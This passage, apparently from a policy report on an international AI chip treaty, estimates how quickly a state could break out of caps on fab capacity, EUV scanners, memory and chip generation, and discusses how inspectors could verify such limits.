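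A treaty that only leaves a fab with poor yields therefore gains little time against a small target. It gains much more if the line can't make working chips at all, which can happen when a single step is out of tolerance. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometres and that yield goes to zero if anything in the scanner is wrong.

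New fabs show roughly how long a fab without tools takes to start production. TSMC began installing more than 1,300 tools at Fab 18 in early 2019 and finished in eight months, AnandTech reports. High-volume production began in the second quarter of 2020, more than a year after the first tools arrived. Samsung moved equipment into its plant at Taylor, Texas, in April 2026 and aims for trial production by the end of the year and mass production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. Both companies were also introducing a new process, so a state that reinstalled familiar tools to run a familiar process should need less time.

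A state with no fab would also need time to build one. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) gives an average of 18 to 24 months, and Patel says two to three years. Both estimates are much longer than the 25 weeks in the reference case.

### Memory

The reference fab can make 720,000 processors a month, but they are of no use without HBM. If the state can obtain only enough memory for 50,000 accelerators a month, the fab's own capacity hardly affects breakout time. Making 100,000 accelerators then takes about 33 weeks, and making a million takes more than two years.

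A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is quite plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American chip designers were using 97% of the world's HBM by the last quarter of 2025. Memory also takes more wafers than processors do. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of data center capacity built with Nvidia's Rubin accelerators requires about 61,000 processor wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.

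Memory problems can delay even the market leader, Nvidia. KeyBanc Capital Markets concluded that problems qualifying HBM4 slightly delayed the production ramp of Nvidia's Rubin in 2026, according to LaPedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*.

A state can ease the shortage by designing accelerators that use less memory or by buying memory early. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB and its later B300 has 288 GB, so the same supply can equip more than three times as many H100s. As an example of early buying, Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung exported around 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect. If most of them held 16 GB, as Epoch AI assumes, those shipments could equip 1.4 million accelerators with 80 GB each.

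The state also doesn't need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until packaging starts, about 16 weeks after the first AI wafer enters the reference fab. A treaty provision that delayed HBM deliveries by three months would therefore add nothing to breakout time, as long as the state ordered the HBM on the day it started its first AI wafers.

### What one EUV scanner can do

If a treaty removed all but one EUV scanner, that scanner would have to expose each wafer once for every EUV layer. The number of wafers it could serve per month would therefore be its monthly wafer exposures divided by the number of EUV layers. *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) shows that the same division holds for a group of scanners, whether each scanner handles a single layer or all of them move from layer to layer together.

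Paul van Gerven of the trade magazine Bits&Chips reports that ASML rates its NXE:3600D scanner at 160 wafers an hour. If it runs 80% of the time, it makes about 92,000 exposures in a 30-day month. TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV for up to 14 layers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. One scanner could therefore handle the EUV layers of about 6,600 wafers a month, enough for 237,000 accelerators at 36 good dies per wafer.

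The 80% uptime is a reasonable guess. ASML put average uptime at about 75% in 2019, or 85% for customers who skipped upgrades, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. The rated speed is more doubtful because ASML measures it at a fixed dose (the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of wafer), and layers that need a higher dose take longer.

Patel estimates that a scanner actually processes about 75 wafers an hour, with 90% uptime. An older estimate from SemiAnalysis, Patel's own firm, implies almost the same monthly throughput per scanner. It says ten scanners could support about 15,000 wafers a month at 30 to 35 exposures per wafer. Chen estimates fewer than 50 wafers an hour, based on the size of an order that the memory maker SK hynix placed with ASML. This is the weakest of the estimates because it assumes that half the scanners in the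 order were for one particular expansion.

| Source of the speed | Exposures a month | 5 nm wafers a month | Accelerators a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's rating, 80% uptime | 92,000 | 6,600 | 237,000 |
| Patel | 49,000 | 3,500 | 125,000 |
| Chen | 25,000 | 1,800 | 64,000 |

Newer scanners are faster. ASML now ships the NXE:3800E, rated at 220 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025), and has specified its successor at 260, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But finer processes use more EUV layers, so each scanner can serve fewer wafers. At 3 nm, Patel counts 20 layers, while SemiAnalysis's estimates range from about 25 to as many as 35. A scanner at ASML's 160-wafer rating would therefore serve only 2,600 to 4,600 wafers a month.

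At full capacity, the reference fab needs 280,000 exposures a month, which takes just over three scanners at ASML's rated speed or about six at Patel's. If the treaty removed all but one scanner, the state would need two to seven weeks of production to make 100,000 accelerators, up from four days. At Patel's speed, removing the scanners would add less than three weeks to a breakout of nearly six months for 100,000 accelerators, and more than six months to a breakout for a million.

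These figures assume that the scanner never has a long breakdown and that the fab keeps enough of every other tool. Every wafer has to return to the only scanner 14 times, so a serious fault in it would stop the whole line.

### How the inputs change the answer

The following table changes one input at a time, using a 30-day month. Only the third row includes any preparation.

| Case | Weeks to 100,000 accelerators | Weeks to 1 million |
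|---|---|---|
| Reference fab | 25 | 30 |
| Fab already full of AI wafers | 11 | 16 |
| 24 weeks of preparation | 49 | 54 |
| Yield of 20% instead of 60% | 26 | 42 |
| One EUV scanner, at Patel's speed | 27 | 58 |
| HBM for 50,000 accelerators a month | 33 | 110 |

Extra preparation adds 24 weeks to both targets. Lower yield and the loss of scanners add little time to the smaller target but months to the larger one. In the reference case, production takes up half the total time only when the state wants about four million accelerators, roughly a fifth of the world stock that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

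Negotiators therefore have to decide how many accelerators would be dangerous before they can choose among provisions. If 100,000 is enough, they should concentrate on preparation and try to keep AI wafers out of the fab, since capacity limits would have to be extremely tight to make a difference. If the danger begins at several million, capacity and memory matter much more. The number may also fall as developers learn to train dangerous systems with less computing power, which would make capacity limits much less useful.

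### Where each provision acts

A limit on output and a limit on capacity affect different terms in the breakout calculation. Scher and colleagues explain that the yearly production limit in the MIRI draft is meant to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest expansion. This limit reduces the stock of chips a state holds on the day it leaves the treaty. But the fab still has its tools and can run them at full speed the next day, so only a limit on the tools themselves reduces monthly output after breakout.

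| Provision | Term affected | Effect on a state that breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on chip output | Stock held | It starts with fewer accelerators |
| Cap on installed capacity | Monthly output | It has fewer tools to process wafers |
| Limit on chip generation or ban on EUV | Preparation, monthly output | It has to develop a finer process or make do with slower chips |
| Sealed storage of surplus tools | Preparation | It has to reinstall and requalify the tools |
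| Destruction of surplus tools | Preparation | It has to buy or build replacements |
| Conversion to older chips | Preparation | It has to change the tools and process back |
| Controls on photomasks | Preparation | It has to make or import a full set |
| Controls on spare parts and consumables | Monthly output | Its tools stop as supplies run out |
| Limit on in-country design | Preparation | It has to design a chip for its own process |
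| Limit on packaging | Packaging and test, monthly output | It has to build or expand packaging lines |
| Limit on unfinished AI chips | Cycle time | It has to start from blank wafers |
| Limit on HBM stocks | Monthly output | It has to find a new supply of memory |

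## Caps on chip output and installed capacity

A treaty can cap chip production in three ways. An output cap limits how many AI accelerators a state makes in a year. A wafer-start cap limits how many blank wafers its fabs start processing each month, whatever chips they carry. A tool cap limits the machines in the fab, for instance the number of EUV scanners, much as the Iran nuclear deal limited centrifuges to 5,060.

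While a state complies, any of these caps can hold its production of accelerators at the same level. But a fab can meet an output cap by making phone chips instead, and a wafer-start cap by idling tools. In either case, after the state leaves the treaty, the fab can return to making accelerators at its full rate once it has enough operators, chemicals and blank wafers.

### Article VI, paragraph 7

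Article VI, paragraph 7 of the MIRI draft caps the yearly output of AI chips. Scher and colleagues intend the cap to prevent both stockpiling and excess production capacity. It works against stockpiling but does little about capacity. It might discourage companies from buying tools solely for AI chips, but they would still have every reason to buy the same tools for phone and computer chips.

The draft's rules on equipment trade might close this gap. Under paragraph 4, the Executive Council must agree by consensus before one member transfers AI chipmaking equipment to another, and it must weigh the risk that the recipient will withdraw. Paragraph 6 leaves members free to trade equipment for other advanced chips. The same scanner can print both kinds of chip, so the effect of these rules depends largely on how an annex that nobody has written yet defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment".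 If the definition covers every tool that could make AI chips, paragraph 4 comes close to a cap on tools for states that import them. If it covers only tools that already make AI chips, a member could build a huge phone-chip fab without breaking paragraph 7.

The Council also doesn't have to set a limit, and either the United States or China could block one. Nor does the paragraph divide the total among members. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Countries or blocs would assign quotas to their own manufacturers through licences, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate use. The paper's other model is OPEC, the oil producers' group, which illustrates the weakness of output caps, since a producer that cuts its output keeps its wells and can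 pump more as soon as it wants to. This weakness matters less for the paper's aim, which is to slow the growth of computing power.

### Setting the number

A cap that allows for replacement and modest growth, as the MIRI draft intends, follows from three inputs:

**Annual cap = fleet ÷ chip lifetime + fleet × growth allowance**

Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips for the world fleet. Scher and colleagues say only that AI chips typically last a few years, so this example assumes five and allows the fleet to grow by 5% a year. The cap is 4.04 million chips for replacement plus 1.01 million for growth, or about 5 million a year. If chips last only three years, the cap rises to 7.7 million, so a government that wants a generous cap will argue for a short lifetime. Even 5% growth would be far slower than the industry plans. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025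 forecast of a tenfold increase in AI computing power within two years.

The formula also assumes that chips of every age are equally common, but in a fast-growing fleet most chips are new. If the fleet had doubled every year, only about 3% of its chips would reach the age of five in the treaty's first year. The formula would allow members to replace 20%, and the fleet would grow by more than a fifth. Negotiators could avoid this by permitting a replacement only when an old chip is destroyed. The MIRI draft would support this rule, since its inspectorate already certifies the destruction of discarded chips and counts them as working until then. Iran had to follow a similar one-for-one rule when it replaced broken centrifuges.

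Making five million single-die accelerators would take about 11,700 wafer starts a month at 36 good processors per wafer. The reference fab could supply the whole world under this cap with two-fifths of its capacity unused.

Suppose the reference fab belongs to a state with a tenth of the world fleet. The state's quota is about 505,000 accelerators a year, which takes 1,170 wafer starts a month, or 6% of the fab's capacity. The table shows how long the state would need to break out. It assumes that idle tools restart at once and excludes accelerators in stock and AI wafers already in the fab.

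| How the state keeps to its quota | Weeks to 100,000 accelerators | Weeks to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Output or wafer-start cap, all tools in place | 25 | 30 |
| Tool cap of one EUV scanner, at Patel's speed | 27 | 58 |
| Tool cap of exactly 1,170 wafers a month | 34 | 126 |

With all the tools in place, breakout takes exactly as long as it would without a cap.

### How small the fab would have to be

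A tool cap has to be very low to delay a small breakout. A hundred thousand accelerators need about 2,800 wafers. Starting that many wafers would take a year if the cap limited the fab to about 230 a month, just over 1% of the reference fab's capacity. For a million accelerators, the limit would be about 2,300 a month. If negotiators want the whole breakout to last a year, they can also count the 24 weeks that the last wafer spends in processing, packaging and testing, which raises the limits to about 425 and 4,250 wafers a month.

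These numbers are tiny compared with real production. *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm capacity had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026. Taiwanese press reports cited in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) put it at 180,000 by the end of the year, with another 90,000 at 2 nm. The 2 nm figure may be low, since TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gives a higher one. If TSMC got as many good processors from each 3 nm wafer as the reference fab does, it could start enough wafers for 100,000 accelerators in about 11 hours, and for a million in less than five days.

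A tool cap of 230 wafers a month may not be possible, because a fab can't install a fraction of a scanner. By the estimates used earlier, one EUV scanner can serve between 1,800 and 6,600 wafers a month on a 5 nm process, and even the lowest figure is almost eight times that limit. A cap of one scanner is about right for a target of a million accelerators but far too loose for 100,000. To go lower, the treaty would have to remove EUV scanners altogether or limit another stage of production.

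### Phone and computer chips

An output cap costs less than a tool cap because a fab can use the rest of its capacity for other products. A tool cap removes that capacity for all customers. At 2,300 wafers a month, a fab could make at most about 1.4 million phone processors of 100 square millimetres each, compared with 12 million at the reference fab's full rate.

The business at stake includes TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm processes, which brought in 61% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증* (황, 2026). Smartphones accounted for 21% of total revenue that quarter and high-performance computing for 68%, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. High-performance computing includes AI accelerators, but also processors for PCs and ordinary servers.

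Negotiators also can't simply cap AI chip lines and leave phone chip lines alone, because Nvidia and Apple are the dominant customers for the same advanced capacity at TSMC. Amazon's chip unit also recently obtained more 3 nm capacity as it expanded its AI designs (Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). TSMC is converting some 5 nm tools to 3 nm production, Chen writes, so a tool cap that covered only one process node would quickly go out of date.

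Negotiators could instead cap the tools that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or do advanced packaging. AI uses nearly all the output of both, so phone makers would lose little.

### Checking production

Inspectors can verify an output cap by following wafers through the fab, starting with those going in, and checking that the numbers agree at each stage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests three ways to catch a declared fab that under-reports its production: instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of everything leaving the site. A fab that secretly processes more wafers has to buy more blank wafers, gases and light-sensitive resist. Electricity is a cruder measure because idle tools draw power too.

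Photomasks show whether a wafer carries phone chips or AI chips, which none of these checks does. Inspectors who know which masks belong to AI designs can choose one from each set and count the wafers exposed through it. The masks also look different, because a scanner can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at once. A processor die as big as the H100's nearly fills that area, while a phone-chip mask usually holds several copies of the design.

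Fabs commonly burn an identifier into each die during wafer testing, before packaging. It records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, according to nacicankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. Inspectors at the packaging plant could read these identifiers and match them to the wafers they had counted. *Silicon provenance*, from the chip equipment industry's trade body SEMI, describes the same kind of record running from raw wafer to finished device. Inspectors could also check the total against the number of HBM stacks used.

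The obvious way to cheat is to report good dies as rejects. Suppose the fab in the example gets 36 good dies per wafer but reports 30. To fill its quota of 505,000 dies, it starts about 16,800 wafers a year and can report 101,000 good dies as scrap, enough for one small breakout. Inspectors would have to retest a random sample of the rejects and watch the fab destroy the rest.

Wafers are also easy to move. Scher and colleagues note that under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles big enough to carry a missile. The wafers for 100,000 accelerators fit in about 110 boxes of 25, which a van could carry, so inspectors at a fab would have to open boxes.

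A tool cap is simpler to check because an EUV scanner is about the size of a bus. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors calculate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This gives only a rough ceiling, since estimates of one scanner's throughput differ by a factor of almost four. A state might also hide extra machines inside a declared fab, so inspectors would compare the building with its plans and look for secret rooms.

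### Protecting trade secrets

Fab owners will object, with reason, that these counts give away commercial secrets, since the number of good dies per wafer reveals the yield. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a general conflict between transparency and security, in which a state believes that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less secure.

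Part of the answer is to collect less data. Inspectors need to know how many wafers passed through a scanner, but not its settings. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its die records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. The records would stay private unless cleared inspectors needed them. The fingerprint can't show that the records were complete to begin with. nacicankaya thinks it far-fetched that a fab would have left chips out of past records, but a production cap would give fabs a strong motive to leave chips out, so inspectors would still need their own wafer count.

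Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, recommend neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving methods of sharing data. Their main concern is tampering, but a neutral verifier could also hold the yield figures and tell governments only whether the fab was within its quota.

### Ways around a cap

A state can also make more computing power while reporting its numbers honestly. How it would do so depends on what the treaty counts.

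If the treaty caps wafers, a state can still make more chips by improving its yield. At the 40% to 70% yields in Epoch AI's range, each wafer gives 24 to 42 good processors, so the 14,000 wafers a year in the example could produce between 337,000 and 589,000 accelerators. If the treaty caps the number of tools, the state can upgrade them. ASML's newer scanners are rated more than a third faster than the NXE:3600D, so the treaty should limit total exposures per hour as well as the number of machines.

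If the treaty counts accelerators, the state can make each one more powerful. The lithography scanner's exposure field limits the size of a single die, but Nvidia's B200 already joins two large dies in one package. Counting H100-equivalents solves this, provided that the state reports performance honestly. The state could understate performance by using firmware to slow the chip, then remove the limit after leaving the treaty. A treaty should count the hardware's full performance without such limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes two tests for false specifications. Inspectors can compare a new chip with known ones for an approximate answer, or strip it layer by layer and scan the circuits for a precise one.

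Relabelling is harder to stop. Scher and colleagues say that large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices make today's AI chips easy to recognise. They also concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and their definition includes hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for AI. A state could make large processors, call them graphics or networking chips, and add the memory only when it broke out. Inspectors who sampled wafers partway through production would see the matrix circuits, but phones and PCs also contain smaller versions of them, so the treaty would need a threshold, perhaps based on computing power per die. Designers would then aim just below it.

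*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a stricter control for fabs that make security processors. Manufacturers could lock their machines to one approved design, and an international representative would have to authorise any change. In an ordinary foundry, such a lock would make relabelling difficult, but the representative would also have to approve every new design, including those for phone chips. The lock would lengthen breakout only if the state's engineers needed more time to defeat it than to make a new set of masks.

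## Limits on chip generation and bans on EUV lithography

A fab with even one EUV scanner has enough capacity for a small breakout. A stricter treaty could ban EUV scanners, or forbid members to make chips more advanced than a certain generation. Neither rule would limit how many chips a fab could produce. If a state broke out, its accelerators would be slower and use more electricity until its engineers developed a finer process.

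A ban on EUV lithography takes away one type of machine, but engineers can still make chips as fine as their DUV scanners allow. A 28 nm ceiling restricts the chips themselves, and a fab that complies may still have DUV scanners capable of much finer work.

### Why node names make poor treaty language

A treaty that allowed 7 nm processes and banned 6 nm ones would permit SMIC's N+3 but ban TSMC's less dense N6, and a company could get around the ban by renaming its process. N+3 is the best process at SMIC, China's largest foundry, and counts as 7 nm, while TSMC's N6 is named for 6 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open chips from both processes and measured them under electron microscopes. They found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6.

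Transistor density is a better measure. Ahmad and Wagner calculate it from the area of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate (weighted at 60%) and a storage cell (40%). But foundries offer both compact and fast versions of these circuits, so a treaty would have to specify the most compact version the process allows. It would also have to count each layer of silicon separately. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, plans to stack layers of logic and quotes density per package, so its figures will rise even if SMIC's process stays the same.

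Gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, is easy to measure but varies little among advanced chips. It is 57 nm on both N+3 and N6, and Ahmad and Wagner put the practical limit at 48 nm even with EUV. Wire spacing can be misleading. The tightest wires on N+3 repeat every 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm on Intel's newest laptop processors, even though Intel's process is far more advanced overall.

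Transistor type is a clearer dividing line. Transistors at 28 nm are flat, while finer processes use upright fins and the newest wrap the gate around the channel. An inspector can tell these types apart with a microscope, so the test works for a limit near 28 nm. It would not work for a limit between 14 nm and 5 nm, because fins are used from Intel's 22 nm process through TSMC's 3 nm.

A treaty can also regulate the scanner. Wavelength clearly distinguishes EUV scanners, which use 13.5 nm light, from the DUV scanners used for advanced chips, which use 193 nm light. Overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner lines up one pattern on another, helps distinguish better DUV scanners from worse ones. Inspectors could check overlay only by exposing test wafers or relying on the manufacturer's figures.

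### The lines in export rules

Governments already use several of these measures in export controls. The American rules of October 2022 cover logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer and any with non-planar transistors, such as fins, so renaming a process does not get around them. The Dutch rules of 2023 describe the machine instead, and require a licence for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better. (An immersion scanner is a DUV scanner with a layer of water between lens and wafer, which lets it print finer patterns.)

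The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets a stricter threshold, defining "advanced" chips as those made on a process at least as advanced as 28 nm. But the threshold applies to trade with non-members. Members may continue making such chips, so the draft does not limit chip generation. It also defines the threshold by node name alone.

None of these limits reliably keeps a fab from making 7 nm chips. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with The Substrate in June 2026, says China can still import ASML's NXT:1980Di, a 2015 immersion scanner that can be used to make 7 nm chips. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end those sales.

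Promises about how a tool will be used are weaker still. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports, citing research by the think tank CSIS, that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers they would use etching, deposition and inspection tools only for chips less advanced than 14 nm, then resold the equipment. The suppliers could not enforce the promise, because the same tools also work for more advanced chips.

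### How DUV scanners make finer chips

ASML's NXT:2000i, one of its better immersion scanners, has a resolution of 38 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *China poised to break 5nm barrier*. A line and the gap beside it therefore take up at least 76 nm. To print lines closer together, engineers use multi-patterning, which builds one layer in several stages.

The simplest version of multiple patterning splits the pattern between two masks, each with every second line. The scanner prints half the lines, another machine etches them, and the scanner prints the rest in between. If the second exposure lands a few nanometres off, the gaps become uneven and the chip may fail.

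Self-aligned double patterning avoids much of this risk:

1. The scanner prints lines 80 nm apart, and an etching tool cuts them into a temporary material.
2. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin, even film, including the sides of the lines.
3. An etching tool cuts straight down. It clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides.
4. Another etch removes the temporary lines. Two thin walls remain for each original line, now 40 nm apart.
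5. The walls serve as a stencil for etching the layer underneath. Further exposures cut the resulting lines to length.

For quadruple patterning, engineers repeat steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the new starting lines. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the transistor fins on N+3 this way, starting from lines 128 nm apart and ending with fins 32 nm apart. SMIC also appears to use quadruple patterning for the most closely spaced wires and double patterning for the two wiring layers above them. The wires in those two layers repeat every 38 and 40 nm, which is already at the limit of double patterning.

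Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future SMIC process, which they call N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV. It would probably need quadruple patterning on more of the wiring. They think each change is plausible on its own, but that together the changes would cost more and leave less room for error than SMIC's last step. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that Huawei has filed patents on quadruple patterning for this purpose.

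### What multi-patterning costs

There are no good public figures for SMIC's cycle time, but the reference fab allows a rough estimate. Its 5 nm process uses 81 masks, 14 of them for EUV, and takes 14 weeks. If a DUV process needed three or four exposures in place of each EUV exposure, it would add 28 to 42 masked steps. At the reference fab's pace of just over a day per masked step, a wafer would spend another five to seven weeks in the fab.

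The extra exposures also take up scanner time. If an immersion scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, the reference fab would need only seven to ten more of them to replace its EUV scanners. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) puts the price of an ASML immersion scanner at nearly $90 million, compared with over $200 million for its most advanced EUV models. A state could easily afford the extra machines if a supplier were willing to sell them.

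Yield suffers more, because every added exposure, film and etch is another chance to ruin the wafer. CSIS estimated SMIC's 7 nm yield at about 20%, though that estimate is now old. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart for analysis, who expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3 as well.

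Huawei seems to have adapted its designs to poor yields. Its 910C accelerator has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change, because Huawei now depends more on SMIC and less on dies from TSMC. Under Murphy's yield model, if a 665-square-millimetre die yields 20%, a 400-square-millimetre die on the same process yields about 35%. A wafer then gives about 49 good dies instead of 15, and the total area of working silicon nearly doubles.

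### What SMIC produces without EUV

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reported that Nikkei's sources put the national figure at under 20,000 wafers in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within two years. Part of the gap may be the difference between installed capacity and actual output.

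Even at 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would match the reference fab's capacity. At 49 good dies per wafer, that would be enough for about 490,000 two-die accelerators a month, if SMIC stopped making phone chips and Huawei could get enough memory.

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, on government orders. Hua Hong may reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Inspectors would then have to watch more than one company's fabs.

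### Equal computing capacity on older processes

An accelerator made on an older process has fewer transistors in the same area, and each transistor uses more energy. The table below shows roughly what a state would need to match 100,000 H100s. It assumes the same die size, clock speed and design quality for every process, and a 60% yield. The densities for 5 nm and 7 nm come from Ahmad and Wagner, using N+3 to represent 7 nm. For 14 nm and 28 nm, the table assumes 29 million and 14 million transistors per square millimetre. The power figures start from one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including the rest of the data center, and apply TSMC's advertised savings for each new generation.

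| Process | Accelerators needed | Wafers | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 100,000 | 2,800 | 100 |
| 7 nm | 120,000 | 3,400 | 140 |
| 14 nm | 480,000 | 13,000 | 370 |
| 28 nm | 990,000 | 27,000 | 1,200 |

Comparing actual products would make older processes look worse. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm accelerator, has less than a third of the H100's computing capacity on a die of about the same size. Much of that difference comes from the H100's better design, and a state that broke out would keep its design knowledge.

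On the other hand, the table overstates how useful 28 nm chips would be. Older transistors switch more slowly, so a real 28 nm accelerator would probably run at a lower clock speed, and the state would need more accelerators. Developers would also lose some computing capacity to coordinating ten times as many chips.

Memory and packaging would be a bigger problem than wafers. An H100 has five 16 GB stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 100,000 of them need 500,000 stacks. 990,000 accelerators with only one stack each would need almost twice as many stacks and about ten times as many packages. A gigawatt of electricity would be expensive and easy to notice, but a large state could supply it.

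### How much time an EUV ban adds

The next table puts these figures into the breakout formula. It assumes the reference fab's capacity and a working process, so it includes no preparation time. Cycle time is 20 weeks for 7 nm with multi-patterning. For 14 nm and 28 nm it is 12 weeks, the average for all chips. The table also assumes that packaging and test take 10 weeks and that memory is available.

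| Process the fab runs | Weeks to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Weeks to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm with EUV | 25 | 30 |
| 7 nm with DUV, 60% yield | 31 | 37 |
| 7 nm with DUV, SMIC's likely yield and small dies | 31 | 41 |
| 14 nm | 25 | 50 |
| 28 nm | 28 | 81 |

An EUV ban adds about six weeks to a small breakout and seven to eleven weeks to a large one, if the state keeps its immersion scanners. Most of the delay comes from the longer cycle time.

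It is fair to assume a working 7 nm DUV process. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, before its first EUV process, and designers would want the best chips that the treaty allowed. Under an EUV ban, TSMC and its rivals would presumably move their phone chips to 7 nm DUV lines, which would then be running and well tuned on the day of a breakout.

Older processes can reach the smaller target quickly because their wafers spend less time in the fab. A 28 nm ceiling delays that breakout by only three weeks if the state accepts 28 nm accelerators and can package enough of them. The same ceiling delays a breakout to a million H100-equivalents by almost a year, and the accelerators would draw about 12 gigawatts.

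The state could instead try to return to a finer process, and how long that takes would depend mostly on its preparation. SMIC went from N+2 in late 2023 to N+3 about two years later, which gives a rough idea of how long a new DUV process takes to develop. A fab that had run the process before would need less time, depending on what inspectors did with its old equipment when the treaty took effect. Negotiators who want a ceiling on chip generation to hold should therefore also restrict immersion scanners, or at least the etching and deposition tools that multi-patterning requires.

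### Checking a ceiling

An EUV ban is among the simplest arms control measures to verify. Inspectors only have to look for scanners, and any scanner that can run puts the state in violation. They don't have to count wafers or estimate throughput.

Verifying a limit on chip generation requires laboratory work but little cooperation from the country being checked. Ahmad and Wagner measured chips from phones on public sale, and a rival government could do the same. They warn that measurements of features a few nanometres across are only approximate when taken from a handful of cuts, so a treaty should leave a margin around its limit. At a declared fab, inspectors could choose wafers from the production line to examine.

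Research lines are the weak point of a limit on chip generation. A fab could sell nothing finer than 28 nm while its engineers ran a few 7 nm wafers a week and tuned the process. The state would then have done most of its preparation before leaving the treaty. The limit has to cover experimental wafers as well as products, and inspectors have to sample both.

### China's own scanners

The delay from an EUV ban depends on ASML being the only supplier of EUV scanners. Once a state can build its own, giving up imported scanners delays its breakout less. China is the state most likely to do this, and in 2026 it made more progress with DUV than with EUV.

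In July, Reuters reported that a state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV scanners (The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026)). The Information reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML expects to ship 130 immersion scanners in 2026 (ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026)). Reuters' source said the Chinese scanner needs more testing and remains far behind ASML's, and ChinaTechNews.com reports that the Chinese machines still contain some critical Japanese parts.

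The older state-backed firm SMEE says that Chinese suppliers provide over 90% of the key components in its chipmaking scanners (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). That figure doesn't measure how finely the scanners print. Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in etching and deposition, as James (2026) notes in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, and multi-patterning relies heavily on both.

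If they performed like ASML's, twenty immersion scanners a year would be more than enough to replace the EUV scanners in the reference fab, which by the estimate above would take seven to ten. A month before the July news, the AI Futures Project forecast large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese scanners in the mid-2030s. A few machines still in testing don't refute that forecast, though ChinaTechNews.com treats the news as an embarrassment for the project. TrendForce reports that analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume production of the scanners themselves in two to five years.

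Chinese EUV machines are much further off. In early 2025 China completed a prototype that produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips by that December. The government is aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by TrendForce (2025). TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that engineers built the machine partly from salvaged and second-hand components and are struggling to match the mirrors made by Zeiss of Germany.

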